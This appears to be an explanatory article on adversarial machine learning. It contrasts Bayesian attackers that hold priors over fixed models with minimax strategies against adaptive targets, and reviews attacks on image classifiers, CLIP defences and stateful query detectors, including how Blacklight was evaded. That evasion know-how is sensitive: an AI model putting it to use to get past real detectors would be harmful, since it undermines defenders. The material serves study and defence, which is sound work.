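# Manipulating a model that can adapt: from priors over fixed models to minimax and game theory

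## The problem of steering a model whose function is unknown

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how to attack and defend systems that learn from data. In the best-known kind of attack, someone crafts an input that makes a trained model give the wrong answer, such as a spam email that gets past the filter or a photo of a dog that an image classifier labels as an airplane. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, call an input an adversarial example if an attacker designed it to cause a mistake. The input doesn't have to look strange or be a tiny edit of a normal one. Humans can be targets too, since camouflage fools their eyes in much the same way.

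An attacker seldom knows exactly how the target system works. The Bayesian approach is to list the ways it might work, give each a probability, and choose the input with the best average result. This works well as long as the system works the same way whatever the attacker does. But if the system is intelligent enough to see the attack coming and change how it responds, the attacker arguably has to think like a player in a game instead of averaging over possible systems.

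### Attackers, targets and response functions

In *manipulation*, an *attacker* chooses inputs to make another system, the *target*, produce the output the attacker wants. The target's *response function*, f, is the rule by which it turns an input into an output at a given moment.

For a spam filter, f is the rule that sorts emails into spam and legitimate mail. Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, attacked a standard naive Bayes filter, which judges an email by its words, on a public set of emails. They added one "good word", common in legitimate mail and rare in spam, to each spam email. The filter's accuracy fell from 88.6% to 76.1%. The share of spam it missed rose from 19% to about 50%, though that figure varied a lot between runs.

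The filter did not change during any of this. It was a *fixed target*, meaning a model whose response function does not depend on what the attacker does, even if the attacker does not know that function.

Fixed targets are in a bad position. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, describes an attack with almost no cleverness in it: show a classifier ordinary test images until it gets one wrong, then send that image again and again. Take a classifier that errs on 2% of images and an attacker with 10,000 tries. The attacker needs about 50 tries to find a mistake, and the remaining 9,950 all succeed, so an error rate of 2% has turned into one of about 99.5%. Making the classifier random doesn't rescue it. The attacker now has to estimate how often each image works, and decide when to stop looking for a better one. But any image for which the right answer isn't the classifier's most probable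 answer will fool it more than half the time. (A target that answers at random with set probabilities is still a fixed target. The probabilities are part of f.)

Attackers who can't make thousands of attempts need a model of the target. In *Diagonalization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, habryka (2025) describes the steps. The attacker gathers information about the target's internal workings, builds a model from it, samples the model to predict what the target will do, and then searches for inputs that reliably produce the wanted action. If the predictions are accurate and take little compute, the attacker can handle the target "like any other part of the environment" and search by brute force or by gradient descent, which improves an input in many small steps.

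Rios Insua and colleagues point out that almost nobody, except perhaps insiders, has perfect knowledge of the system under attack, and that attackers usually have only partial knowledge. An attacker therefore ends up with several candidate models of the target and has to choose an input without knowing which one is right.

### The Bayesian attacker's rule

Write P(f) for the attacker's *prior*, the probability distribution that states the attacker's beliefs about f before any evidence comes in. Write success(x, f) for the probability that input x gets the wanted output from a target that uses f. The Bayesian attacker then sends

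$$x^* = \arg\max_x \sum_f P(f)\,\text{success}(x, f)$$

The manipulator averages each input's chance of success over all the candidate functions, giving more weight to the likelier ones, and sends the input with the highest average. *Adversarial classification* (2018) describes a slightly more general attacker of this kind. The attacker is uncertain what the classifier will decide, and picks the attack with the highest expected utility, where utility is a score for how much the attacker values each outcome.

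Each reply from the target is evidence about f. If the attacker sends x and sees the reply y, Bayes' rule gives the new beliefs:

$$P(f \mid x, y) = \frac{P(f)\,P(y \mid x, f)}{\sum_{f'} P(f')\,P(y \mid x, f')}$$

The reply raises the weight of candidates under which it was likely and lowers the weight of the others. *A Differentially Private Game Theoretic Approach for Deceiving Cyber Adversaries* (2020) models an attacker who updates this way against a defender who disguises the computers on a network. In each round, the attacker uses Bayes' rule to estimate the probability that the displayed configuration is real, then calculates the expected gain from attacking each configuration. The attacker usually chooses the one with the highest expected gain, but sometimes chooses another.

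A small invented example shows the rule at work. An attacker can send message m1 or message m2. The target applies check f1 or check f2, and has to pick the check without seeing which message is coming. These are the attacker's chances of success:

| | Target applies f1 | Target applies f2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker sends m1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Attacker sends m2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The message with the extremes, m1, nearly always gets past f1 but usually fails against f2. Suppose the attacker does not know which check the target uses and gives each a probability of one half. Then m1's chance of success is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55, and m2's is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.45, so the Bayesian attacker sends m1.

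Message m1 is better whenever the probability p of f1 is above 0.4, not only when the prior is even. Its expected score is 0.2 + 0.7p, while m2's is 0.6 − 0.3p.

The attacker now sends a second message. If m1 succeeded, the probability of f1 rises from 0.5 to 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82, so the attacker sends m1 again, with a 0.77 chance of success. If m1 failed, the probability of f1 drops to 0.05/0.45, or about 0.11, so the attacker switches to m2, which has a 0.57 chance of success. Averaged over both cases, the second message has a 0.68 chance of success, against 0.55 for the first. The 0.13 gain comes from what the attacker learned in the first round, and it depends entirely on the target applying the same check in both rounds.

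### Some vocabulary from game theory

The Bayesian rule has one decision-maker. Game theory deals with two or more, and how well each does depends on what the others do. A children's guessing game illustrates the main terms. One player hides a coin in the left or right hand, and the other guesses which. The guesser wins a coin from the hider if right and loses a coin if wrong.

A *best response* is the choice that does best against a given opposing strategy. If the hider uses the left hand seven times in ten, the guesser's best response is to say "left" every time.

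In a *zero-sum game*, whatever one side gains, the other loses, as with the coins. Attacks on models aren't always zero-sum. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), Goodfellow's overview of the field, gives the example of a defender who wants as many right answers as possible and an attacker who benefits only from certain mistakes. *Optimal Defense Actions Against Test-Set Attacks* accordingly models the attacker and the predictor as players in a game that is not zero-sum. The game of messages and checks is zero-sum if the target cares only about stopping the message.

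A *mixed strategy* picks among actions at random with fixed probabilities. For example, if a hider tosses a second coin to decide which hand to use, no method of guessing will be right more than half the time on average.

A *minimax strategy* is the one with the best guaranteed result against the worst reply. (Many books call it "maximin" when the player is maximising something, as the attacker is.) A guesser who always says "left" can lose every round to a hider who notices, while one who tosses a coin wins half the rounds on average whatever the hider does. The attacker's minimax strategy with two messages is also a mixture, in this case of m1 and m2.

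A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own strategy. The hider and guesser are in equilibrium if both choose by tossing a coin. They aren't if the hider always uses the left hand and the guesser always says "left", because the hider would do better to switch hands.

### The argument against the Bayesian attacker

The argument has four numbered premises, but the word "so" in premises 3 and 4 marks them as inferences, which could fail even if premises 1 and 2 are true.

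1. In writing down P(f), the attacker treats f as independent of the attacker's own strategy.
2. An intelligent target makes f depend on that strategy.
3. So the expected score is no guide to how well an input will do.
4. So the attacker needs a worst-case or equilibrium analysis.

In the example, the attacker with an even prior sends m1 and expects to succeed 55% of the time. If the target can predict this choice, it applies f2, and m1 succeeds 20% of the time.

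Premise 1 concerns whether the response function depends on how the attacker chooses messages. The function can still depend on the *message* itself: a filter that treats long emails differently from short ones has a single f. *Modeling Friends and Foes* (Ortega and Legg, 2018) illustrates the difference with two-armed bandits, machines with two levers, exactly one of which gives a reward in each round. A player gets 1,000 rounds and either tosses a fair coin every time or pulls each lever exactly 500 times by a fixed rule. Both players pull each lever about equally often, so a machine that ignores the player's strategy should reward them equally, and in the simulation it did. Other machines adjusted where they put the reward in response to the player's strategy. Under the paper's formula, the coin-tosser can expect a reward in half the rounds from every machine. The predictable player can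 expect an average reward of about 0.72 per round from a friendly machine, 0.28 from an adversarial one and 0.13 from a very adversarial one.

A prior over fixed functions excludes machines like that. But Bayes' rule allows a broader prior that also includes targets that react to the attacker's strategy. If someone can make such a prior work, premise 1 is true only of careless Bayesians.

Premise 2 is a factual claim about targets, so the evidence for or against it has to come from observing whether systems under attack change, how quickly, and whether the changes track what the attacker is doing. Retraining is one obvious way for a target to adapt. Gilmer and colleagues observe that any attack procedure that ignores the defender's model amounts to a fixed distribution over inputs. If the attacker has to go first, the defender can train a new model on samples from that distribution. Even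 a very crude change can help. Goodfellow considers a classifier that memorises every input and declines to answer when one is repeated, which is enough to keep the error rate under the repeat-the-mistake attack at or below the original error rate. Goodfellow offers this as a toy example, since the attacker could add a little noise to each copy.

That classifier is a *learning target*, which changes its response function by a fixed update rule without reasoning about anyone. Premise 2 is about a *strategic target*, which reasons about the attacker and chooses its response function to serve its own goal. Great skill at a task doesn't make a system strategic in this sense. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, cites work in which superhuman game-playing systems, such as AlphaZero, proved highly vulnerable to adversarial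 attack.

How far premise 3 follows depends on how strongly the target reacts, so "no guide" is a strong phrase. In the example, the target would have to apply f2 more than 60% of the time before m1 became the worse message, so an attacker facing a target that adapts a little would forecast wrongly but still choose the right message. The bandits of Ortega and Legg also vary in how strongly they react. Results on opponents that are slow, limited, partly predictable or still learning therefore bear on premise 3 more than results on perfect opponents do. Rios Insua and colleagues note that learning methods built for a single agent fail when there are several, because the other agents' actions keep changing the environment. A leading remedy is to predict the other agents' moves from how often they have made each one in the past. A Bayesian might reasonably count this as a repair of the expected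 score rather than a replacement for it, because it still predicts the opponent.

The issue with premise 4 is what the attacker should do instead. Minimax, habryka thinks, is about the best strategy available to a player whose opponent can predict every move. *Adversarial Example Games* (Bose, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) also reaches a worst-case analysis, but from a different assumption, that the attacker knows only a broad class of classifiers containing the target and can't query it. Bose and colleagues train an attack generator in a zero-sum game against a representative classifier from the class, and prove that the game has an equilibrium under certain convexity conditions. The attack at that equilibrium has a guarantee against every classifier in the class, including the hardest to fool.

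The target that Bose and colleagues attack is unknown but fixed, so premise 2 is false of it, yet worst-case analysis is still useful. Robust control gives similar evidence. This branch of engineering designs controllers to perform acceptably for every disturbance in a stated set, even though a disturbance such as a gust of wind has no strategy. But Bose and colleagues also found that the pure worst case did not give the most effective attacks in practice. They had to weight the game towards classifiers that do well on ordinary data, which they describe as a way of building in prior knowledge about the target.

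Rios Insua and colleagues object to equilibrium analysis for a different reason. It normally assumes common knowledge, meaning that each side knows the other's payoffs and options. They doubt this holds in security, where adversaries try to hide that information, and recommend modeling the opponent with Bayesian methods instead. Their objection is weaker against a plain worst-case analysis, because the attacker in the example can find the minimax strategy from the table of success probabilities without knowing what the target wants.

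## How an attack changes when the model can change

One way to order the systems that attackers target is from fixed to adaptive. At one extreme, the target is a fixed function that always gives the same answer to the same input, such as a spam filter that nobody has updated in a year. Next come fixed functions that answer at random, then functions that their owners change on a schedule or at random moments, then functions that change because of the inputs they receive. At the other extreme, the target anticipates the attacker and chooses its function accordingly. Most systems under attack lie somewhere between these extremes.

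The attacker's best plan changes on the way up. In the table, "probing" means sending inputs in order to learn about the target.

| Target | Reusing a success | Probing | Timing | Concealment | Acting at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, same answer every time | Always works | Pays off for as long as the model is in service | Doesn't matter | No need | No need |
| Fixed, random answers | Works at a steady rate | Takes several tries per input | Doesn't matter | No need | No need |
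| Changes on a schedule or at random | Works until the next change | Worth less the faster the changes come | Attack has to fit between changes | No need | No need |
| Changes with past inputs | May trigger the change that stops it | Informs the target too | Order and pace of inputs matter | Useful | Useful for avoiding recognisable patterns |
| Anticipates the attacker | Works only if the target didn't expect it | Replies may mislead | A predictable moment is a weakness | Extends to the attacker's method | Needed |

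A defence's name is a poor guide to how much it adapts. Several defences that their designers call adaptive or moving are fixed functions with extra internal steps, and in tests they have tended to fail the way other fixed functions do.

### Fixed functions and substitute models

Against a fixed deterministic function, the repeat-the-mistake attack from the previous section always works once the attacker has found a mistake. Goodfellow calls it the test set attack and gives a formula for the damage. Write r for the classifier's error rate on ordinary images and m for the number of images the attacker may send. Finding a mistake takes 1/r tries on average, so the error rate under attack is about

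$$\tilde{r} = \frac{m - 1/r}{m}$$

Goodfellow's example uses CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos in ten classes, with 10,000 test images. Setting r to 2% gives the 99.5% error rate mentioned earlier.

A more accurate classifier doesn't solve this. With 10,000 tries, r would have to be roughly 0.0001 to keep the error rate under attack down to 5%, and that error rate would still approach 100% as m grows. Goodfellow suspects that on many tasks even the best possible classifier would have an r above 0.0001. Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked examples to make it harder to fool, doesn't help either, because it generally leaves r on ordinary images unchanged or raises it.

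An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer needs more tries. Goodfellow's rough estimate divides r by the number of classes, which on CIFAR-10 means about 500 tries instead of 50. The attack still has a 95% success rate over 10,000 images. In speech recognition, where each possible sentence is its own class, it hardly works.

All of this assumes that an attacker can fail repeatedly without serious consequences. Someone who tests patterned glasses on a face-recognition gate may be arrested at the first failure, whereas someone who uploads fake images to a detector from anonymous accounts can keep trying. But Goodfellow notes that if the gate's software is on sale, the attacker can buy a copy and test the glasses at home.

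An attacker without a copy of the target model can build a substitute, a model trained for the same task. Inputs that fool one model often fool another, though far from always. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) improve the odds in *Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples* by attacking a distribution of substitutes. They treat the weights of one trained network (the numbers that training adjusts) as uncertain, place a bell curve around the trained values, and draw many slightly different networks from it. Then they look for a small change to the image that raises the average error of these networks.

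This applies the Bayesian attacker's rule to real models. Li and colleagues call their distribution a posterior because it takes the training data into account, but it serves as the prior P(f) over the target. The attacker hopes that all networks trained for a task resemble draws from one distribution, so that the target is another draw from it.

Li and colleagues tested the idea on six CIFAR-10 networks whose designs differed from the substitute's. With the stronger of two attack methods, images prepared on the single trained network fooled the six 43% of the time on average. Averaging over draws raised this to 57%. Extra training that made the drawn networks more accurate raised it to 79%, and estimating the spread of the weights from data, instead of assuming it was equal in all directions, raised it to 83%. About half the attacks still failed against one of the six, PyramidNet, perhaps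 because nothing in the distribution was much like it. Li and colleagues concede that the real distribution of targets is unknown and nearly impossible to estimate. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Bayesian Attacks* (2023) also averages over random alterations of the input.

None of the six networks reacted to the attack, so the attacker's assumption that f doesn't depend on the attack was true. A better prior produced a better attack.

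### Fixed functions that answer at random

Suppose the target in the example of messages and checks tosses a fair coin before every message to choose between checks f1 and f2. Message m1 then gets through 55% of the time, and probing cannot raise that rate. But an attacker who needs only one success can keep trying, and has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts.

Goodfellow's 50% floor on an attacker's success rate against random classifiers holds only if any wrong answer counts as success. If the attacker needs one particular wrong answer, the guaranteed success rate may be as low as one divided by the number of classes.

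Some defenses presented as moving targets only choose among fixed models. *MTDeep* (2017) picks a network at random from an ensemble for each image. *Moving Target Defense for Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (2019) calls this a weak form of moving target when the attacker knows the candidates and there are only three to six of them. The only protection then is that the attacker doesn't know which network is in use, and a single image may well fool all of them.

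*Dynamic Defense Approach for Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a defense that randomly changes the number of networks, their designs and the noise added to the input before each prediction. The paper's experiments suggest that this makes attacks harder, since the attacker can't tell in which direction to adjust an image. But the paper also shows that the average output equals that of a fixed weighted ensemble when the selection probabilities match the weights. In that case, an attacker who can average over enough draws is again attacking a fixed function.

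That averaging can take a lot of computation. One popular defence uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to clean each image by adding noise and then removing it. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), later tests found that early reports had overestimated the benefit, and researchers still disagree about how to treat the randomness when measuring it. *Keep It Real* (2025) attacked a weakened version of such a defence on 64 images that the defence had classified correctly. After 100 rounds, the estimate of worst-case accuracy was 14.1%. The attack occupied two high-end graphics processors for two days, partly because of the randomness.

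### Models that adapt to each input

Some defences run an optimisation on each incoming image, either to "purify" the image before classification or to adjust the classifier itself. If the procedure starts afresh with each image, the whole pipeline is still a single function from images to answers, even though it adapts to each input. An attacker who knows the procedure can therefore attack the pipeline as a unit.

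Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, attacked nine such defences in this way. They measured robust accuracy, the share of attacked images that a model still classifies correctly. They also attacked the same classifiers with the adaptation switched off, which shows whether the adaptation has any effect. The results below are for five of the nine defences, all tested on CIFAR-10 with the same limit on how far each pixel could change.

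| What the defence does to each image | Robust accuracy first reported | Croce and colleagues' result | Same classifier without the defence | Computing time compared with that classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises confidence in the classifier's first answer | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Restores structure that natural images share | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Removes traces that a detector associates with attacks | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
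| Cleans it until altered copies get similar answers | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Adds noise, then cleans it with a generative model | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

All nine original reports were too optimistic. Four defences left the classifier easier to fool than it had been without them.

The defence in the top row is an especially clear case of hiding a weakness. It nudges every image to make the classifier more confident in the answer it was already going to give. Apart from rare numerical glitches, this can't turn a wrong answer into a right one, but it does flatten the confidence scores that guide many attacks. When Croce and colleagues switched to an attack that uses only the final answer, the apparent gain of more than 12 points disappeared.

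The generative model in the bottom row helped, scoring 33.7% rather than zero. But fixed classifiers with adversarial training scored above 60% in the same study and took a tiny fraction of the compute to run.

Recent work on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, repeats the pattern. *ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) makes five altered copies of each image by flipping and rotating it, then measures how CLIP's internal representation shifts. The shifts point in scattered directions for clean images but tend to line up for attacked ones, and the defence moves the representation along that shared direction to undo the attack. Against a standard attack, its robust accuracy averaged 76.7% over six datasets, compared with 16.5% for TTC, an earlier defence.

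The defended model's result on CIFAR-10 looked too good, because it got 91.8% of the attacked images right but only 79.4% of the clean ones. Su and Balogh traced this to the standard attack, which pushes an image directly away from its correct label and so leaves evidence of what that label was. When the attack aimed at a particular wrong label instead, average accuracy on another set of six datasets fell from 81.4% to 35.4%. They then designed attacks with full knowledge of the defence, and the more effective one cut the 76.7% to 7.2%. TTC dropped to 1.3% under an attack tailored to it. The 7.2% is still better than undefended CLIP, which gets almost nothing right. The tailored attack also took about four times as long per image as the one on TTC, but that was still only 0.65 seconds, which will deter few attackers.

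*When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) finds that TTC, one of the older methods, is highly vulnerable to a strong 100-step attack, and *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) finds that existing run-time defences degrade sharply as attacks get stronger. *ReACT-CLIP* proposes a replacement that adjusts the strength of the correction to each image, with substantial gains across many types and sizes of attack. But its rule for choosing the strength is calibrated only once, so an attacker who learned the rule would again face a fixed function.

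### Functions that change over time

When a model changes, the same input may be processed by a different function tomorrow. In computer security, defending a system by changing it is called moving target defence. As Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight (2011) explain in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses*, attackers need time to study a system and prepare an attack, and the hope is that the system will have changed enough by then to make the attack fail. Most modern operating systems do something similar by placing parts of a program at random memory addresses, which disrupts many attacks. But Evans and colleagues point out that many versions of this randomization have too few possible arrangements to withstand brute force, and that attackers can also discover the arrangement by probing.

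*Morphence-2.0* (2022) applies the idea to classifiers. It uses a pool of models to answer queries and replaces the whole pool after a set number of queries, so an attacker who has found a weak spot has to use it before then.

The example of messages and checks illustrates how much a target can gain by changing. With a fixed check, the Bayesian attacker's second message had a 0.68 chance of success, against 0.55 for the first, because the first reply gave away information about the check. Suppose instead that, between the two messages, the target tosses a fair coin for a new check with probability s and otherwise keeps the old one. The second message's chance of success falls to 0.68 − 0.175s. Once s passes about 0.74, the chance stays at 0.55, because the attacker's belief returns so close to even odds that m1 is the better choice whatever the first reply was, and probing no longer helps.

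The attacker's chance never drops below its initial value of 0.55, however often the target redraws. Redrawing takes away what attackers learn from the target, but not what they knew beforehand. Attacks prepared on substitute models need no replies from the target, so redrawing should weaken them much less, provided the new models share the old ones' weaknesses. *Morphence-2.0* acknowledges that because its models all derive from one base model, attacks on one would usually carry over to the others unless the design prevented it.

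Defenders who expect to retrain also need to recognise the attacks they should learn from. Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018) argue in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* that a very strict classifier can make this harder, because attackers have to imitate legitimate inputs so closely to evade it that the defender can't separate the two afterwards. They argue that selecting randomly among classifiers also reveals too much to attackers, and recommend hiding which features matter. A simpler classifier may be easier to evade, but attackers who evade it learn less about what legitimate data look like, so their inputs still stand out.

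### Functions that past inputs change

Goodfellow's alternative to a fixed model is a "dynamic" one that keeps changing its decisions while in use. A toy example is a classifier that memorises its inputs and declines to answer repeats. If it must answer, it can respond to repeats at random. An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer then succeeds on a repeat with probability 1/k, where k is the number of classes. The defence also harms honest users who happen to submit the same input, such as two people who check the same legitimate email.

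The toy classifier's memory of past inputs is no use if the attacker has a copy of the model, because the attacker can find mistakes offline and send each one only once. If the classifier has a 2% error rate, screening about 500,000 images would turn up 10,000 different mistakes. Sending only those images would produce an error rate of 100%.

Goodfellow hopes for a model that updates so unpredictably that a stolen copy soon goes out of date. He expects it to need other measures too, such as limits on how many queries a user can make. The amount such a model can change is also limited, because its decisions have to stay roughly correct for ordinary inputs.

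Practical versions look for similar inputs as well as identical ones. An attacker who sees only a model's answers usually has to send long runs of nearly identical images to find out which changes matter. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed keeping a history of queries to catch such runs. Attackers could evade this system by spreading their queries over many accounts, so *Blacklight* (2020) compares compact fingerprints of all queries from all users and refuses those that are too similar. This worked well for a while. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) reports that such defences cut the success of the best attacks to as little as 0%.

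Attackers could not practically evade Blacklight by waiting for it to clear its memory. It needs to do so only about once a day, and its designers calculated that even the fastest attack would take about three years if the attacker paused until each reset.

*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) shows that a defence's refusals, which are meant to stop an attack, can also help the attacker. The attacker can learn from each refusal how similar is too similar, and adjust the attack to stay just outside that limit. Against four defences of this type, including Blacklight, the best of the paper's attacks raised the success rate from close to 0% to almost 100% on several datasets.

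Later attacks didn't need the refusals. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes one that Blacklight never detected, although Blacklight caught the rival attacks 95% to 100% of the time. It escaped because randomness in its queries kept their fingerprints from matching. Tightening the limit would catch more attacks but also more innocent users. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of stills from a security camera, which naturally look alike.

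Defences that remember past queries have done better in malware detection. *MalProtect* (2023) reports that a query attack evaded detectors without memory more than 70% of the time on average, and earlier memory-based defences at least 60% of the time in most cases. With its own system, the peak evasion rate was about 18%. That rate may rise if someone designs an attack to evade MalProtect, since Blacklight's record was also excellent until someone did the same to it.

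Some models keep adjusting themselves to the stream of data they receive, to cope with conditions that differ from their training. An attacker can use that stream to manipulate the model. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) presents an attack on such systems and treats learning during deployment as a security risk in itself. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) tests a defense by mixing attacked images into the stream, but leaves attacks that account for the model's ongoing changes to future work, calling them substantially harder to study.

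### Targets that anticipate the attacker

Even when a defence has a memory, an attacker can learn the rule it follows. Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2024), in *On Adaptive Decision-Based Attacks and Defenses*, observe that operators normally freeze a defence once they deploy it, which lets an attacker find the best response by trial and error. A defender can do the same against an attacker who never varies. The researchers conclude that both sides have to keep learning, and they model the contest as a zero-sum game.

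In the longer study, *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023), the same group trained attacks and defences by reinforcement learning, which adjusts behaviour according to rewards. Their attack got past Blacklight without relying on refusals, and their new defence fully withstood the attack that Feng and colleagues had used to beat it. The group argues that a defence can give misleading answers to suspicious queries instead of openly refusing them, so that the attacker can't trust the replies. They conclude that reactive defences are necessary but not sufficient, because an adaptive attacker will eventually get round any that stay the same.

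A defender can learn the best reply to past attacks without anticipating the next one. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian hypergame approach to equilibrium stability and robustness in moving target defense*, model a defender who does look ahead. The defender spreads protection over several sites, knowing that the attacker will see the arrangement and choose the best response to it. The attacker has only a prior probability distribution over the ways the game might be set up. The defender knows both the true setup and the attacker's prior, and uses both to plan.

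If the defender uses what it knows to make a move that doesn't fit the attacker's understanding of the game, the attacker may realise that this understanding is wrong and change strategy. Zhang and colleagues derive a condition under which the defender's best plan also gives the attacker no reason for suspicion.

In the example of messages and checks, a target that knows the attacker's prior and rule, and sees which messages succeed, can predict both messages. The attacker sends m1 first, so the target applies f2, which m1 passes 20% of the time. If m1 succeeds, the attacker becomes more confident that the check is f1 and sends m1 again, expecting a 77% chance of success. The target keeps f2, so the chance is still 20%. If m1 fails, the attacker switches to m2 and the target switches to f1, which m2 passes 30% of the time. The second message therefore succeeds 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 28%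 of the time, while the attacker expected 68%.

Each update followed Bayes' rule, and each made the attacker's next move easy to predict. Always sending m2 would guarantee at least a 30% chance of success, which is its chance against the check that works best against it. To do better, the attacker has to keep the target from predicting the message, and the obvious way is to choose between the messages at random.

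## Why a prior over fixed models fails and what minimax puts in its place

The Bayesian attacker's forecasts were far too high against a target that could predict the messages. The arithmetic was correct, but the error came from assuming a prior over fixed models. An attacker who instead assumes that the target always makes its best reply arrives at the minimax strategy.

### The assumption that fails

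Write σ for the attacker's strategy, the rule that decides which message to send, and σ(x) for the probability that it picks message x. If the target has to choose its check without seeing the message, the attacker's real chance of success is

$$\sum_f P(f \mid \sigma) \sum_x \sigma(x)\,\text{success}(x, f)$$

P(f | σ) is the probability that the target uses f when the attacker follows σ. The Bayesian attacker uses P(f) instead. For a fixed target the two are equal, because σ does not affect which check the target applies. For a target that can work out σ, the two may be unrelated. In the example, the attacker gave each check a probability of one half, but a target that expects m1 applies f2 every time, so P(f2 | σ) is 1 and the chance of success is 0.20 instead of 0.55.

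Collecting more data can make this worse. Suppose the attacker has sent m2 for months, and the target has settled on f1, the better check against m2. The attacker's records now show f1 every time, so m1 appears to have a 90% chance of getting through. The attacker switches to m1, but the target anticipates the switch and applies f2, so m1 gets through 20% of the time. The records were accurate only for how the target behaves towards an attacker who sends m2.

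Now suppose the attacker assumes that the target will work out σ and pick whichever check is worst for it. P(f | σ) then puts all its weight on that check, and the best σ is the one that does best against its own worst check, which is the definition of a minimax strategy. The minimax attacker is still maximising expected success, but with a particular belief about how f depends on σ. (Other beliefs about that dependence are possible, and the next section takes up priors over them.)

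### Solving the example

Let q be the probability that the attacker sends m1. Against f1, the attack succeeds with probability 0.9q + 0.3(1 − q), or 0.3 + 0.6q. Against f2, it succeeds with probability 0.2q + 0.6(1 − q), or 0.6 − 0.4q. Raising q helps against one check and hurts against the other, so the guarantee is highest where the two are equal:

$$0.3 + 0.6q = 0.6 - 0.4q \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = 0.3$$

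The attacker sends m1 three times in ten, at random, and succeeds 48% of the time against either check.

| Probability of sending m1 | Success against f1 | Success against f2 | Guaranteed success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The attacker sends m1 less often than m2, even though m1 has the highest score in the example, because the target gains most by anticipating m1. When the target switches from f1 to f2, m1's chance of success drops by 0.7, while m2's rises by only 0.3. The two effects cancel only if the attacker sends m1 and m2 in the ratio 3 to 7.

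The target can do the same calculation. If it applies f1 with probability p, the two messages succeed with probabilities 0.2 + 0.7p and 0.6 − 0.3p. These are equal at p = 0.4, where both are 0.48. So the attacker can guarantee a success probability of at least 0.48, and the target can keep it from going any higher. This number is called the *value of the game*.

The attacker could publish the 0.3 without losing anything, because both checks would let through the same share of messages. Only the individual random draws have to stay secret. If the target can predict the attacker's random-number generator, it can predict the messages, and the best guarantee falls to 0.30. If each draw is fresh and unpredictable, the second message also succeeds 48% of the time, whatever the target learned from the first, compared with 28% for the Bayesian attacker.

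With more messages and checks, the method is the same, but the attacker needs a computer. The attacker has to find the probabilities that maximise a number v, subject to success against every check being at least v. This is a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. *Learning Adaptive Defense Strategies* (2026) uses one to find the defender's mixture in a zero-sum network security game, with a separate solution for each state of the network. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) applies the method to image classifiers, using a table of state-of-the-art attacks and defences. The solution depends on the table and guarantees nothing against an attack left out of it.

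### Who moves first

So far, neither side has seen the other's move. If one side can see it, the result changes a great deal.

| What the players know | What happens | Attacker's success |
|---|---|---|
| The target sees the message before it chooses a check | Attacker sends m2, target applies f1 | 0.30 |
| Each side knows only the other's probabilities | Attacker mixes 0.3 to 0.7, target mixes 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.48 |
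| The attacker sees the check before choosing a message | Target applies f2, attacker sends m2 | 0.60 |

Randomising doesn't help the attacker if the target can read the message before choosing a check. Any mixture of m1 and m2 then succeeds between 20% of the time (all m1) and 30% (all m2), so the attacker should always send m2. The target doesn't have to be clever to respond this way, because "apply f2 to m1 and f1 to m2" is a fixed response function. A Bayesian attacker who thought that function likely would also send m2. Game theory is needed when the target must commit to a check before it sees the message but can anticipate how the attacker chooses.

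*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example with classifiers. The inputs are points on a line. Half of them are labeled "minus" and are at 0. The other half are labeled "plus" and are split evenly between −1 and +1. The attacker can move each point by up to 1. The defender has two classifiers. The left one answers "plus" only for points left of −½, and the right one only for points right of +½.

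If the defender commits to either classifier and the attacker knows which, the attacker can make every answer wrong. If the defender tosses a coin to choose between them, the error rate falls to ¾, because moving a minus point left fools only the left classifier and moving it right fools only the right classifier. If the attacker always moves minus points to the right, the defender can use the left classifier every time, and the error rate falls to ½. But if the attacker tosses a coin to decide which way to move each minus point, the error rate stays at ¾ even when the defender knows the attacker is randomizing.

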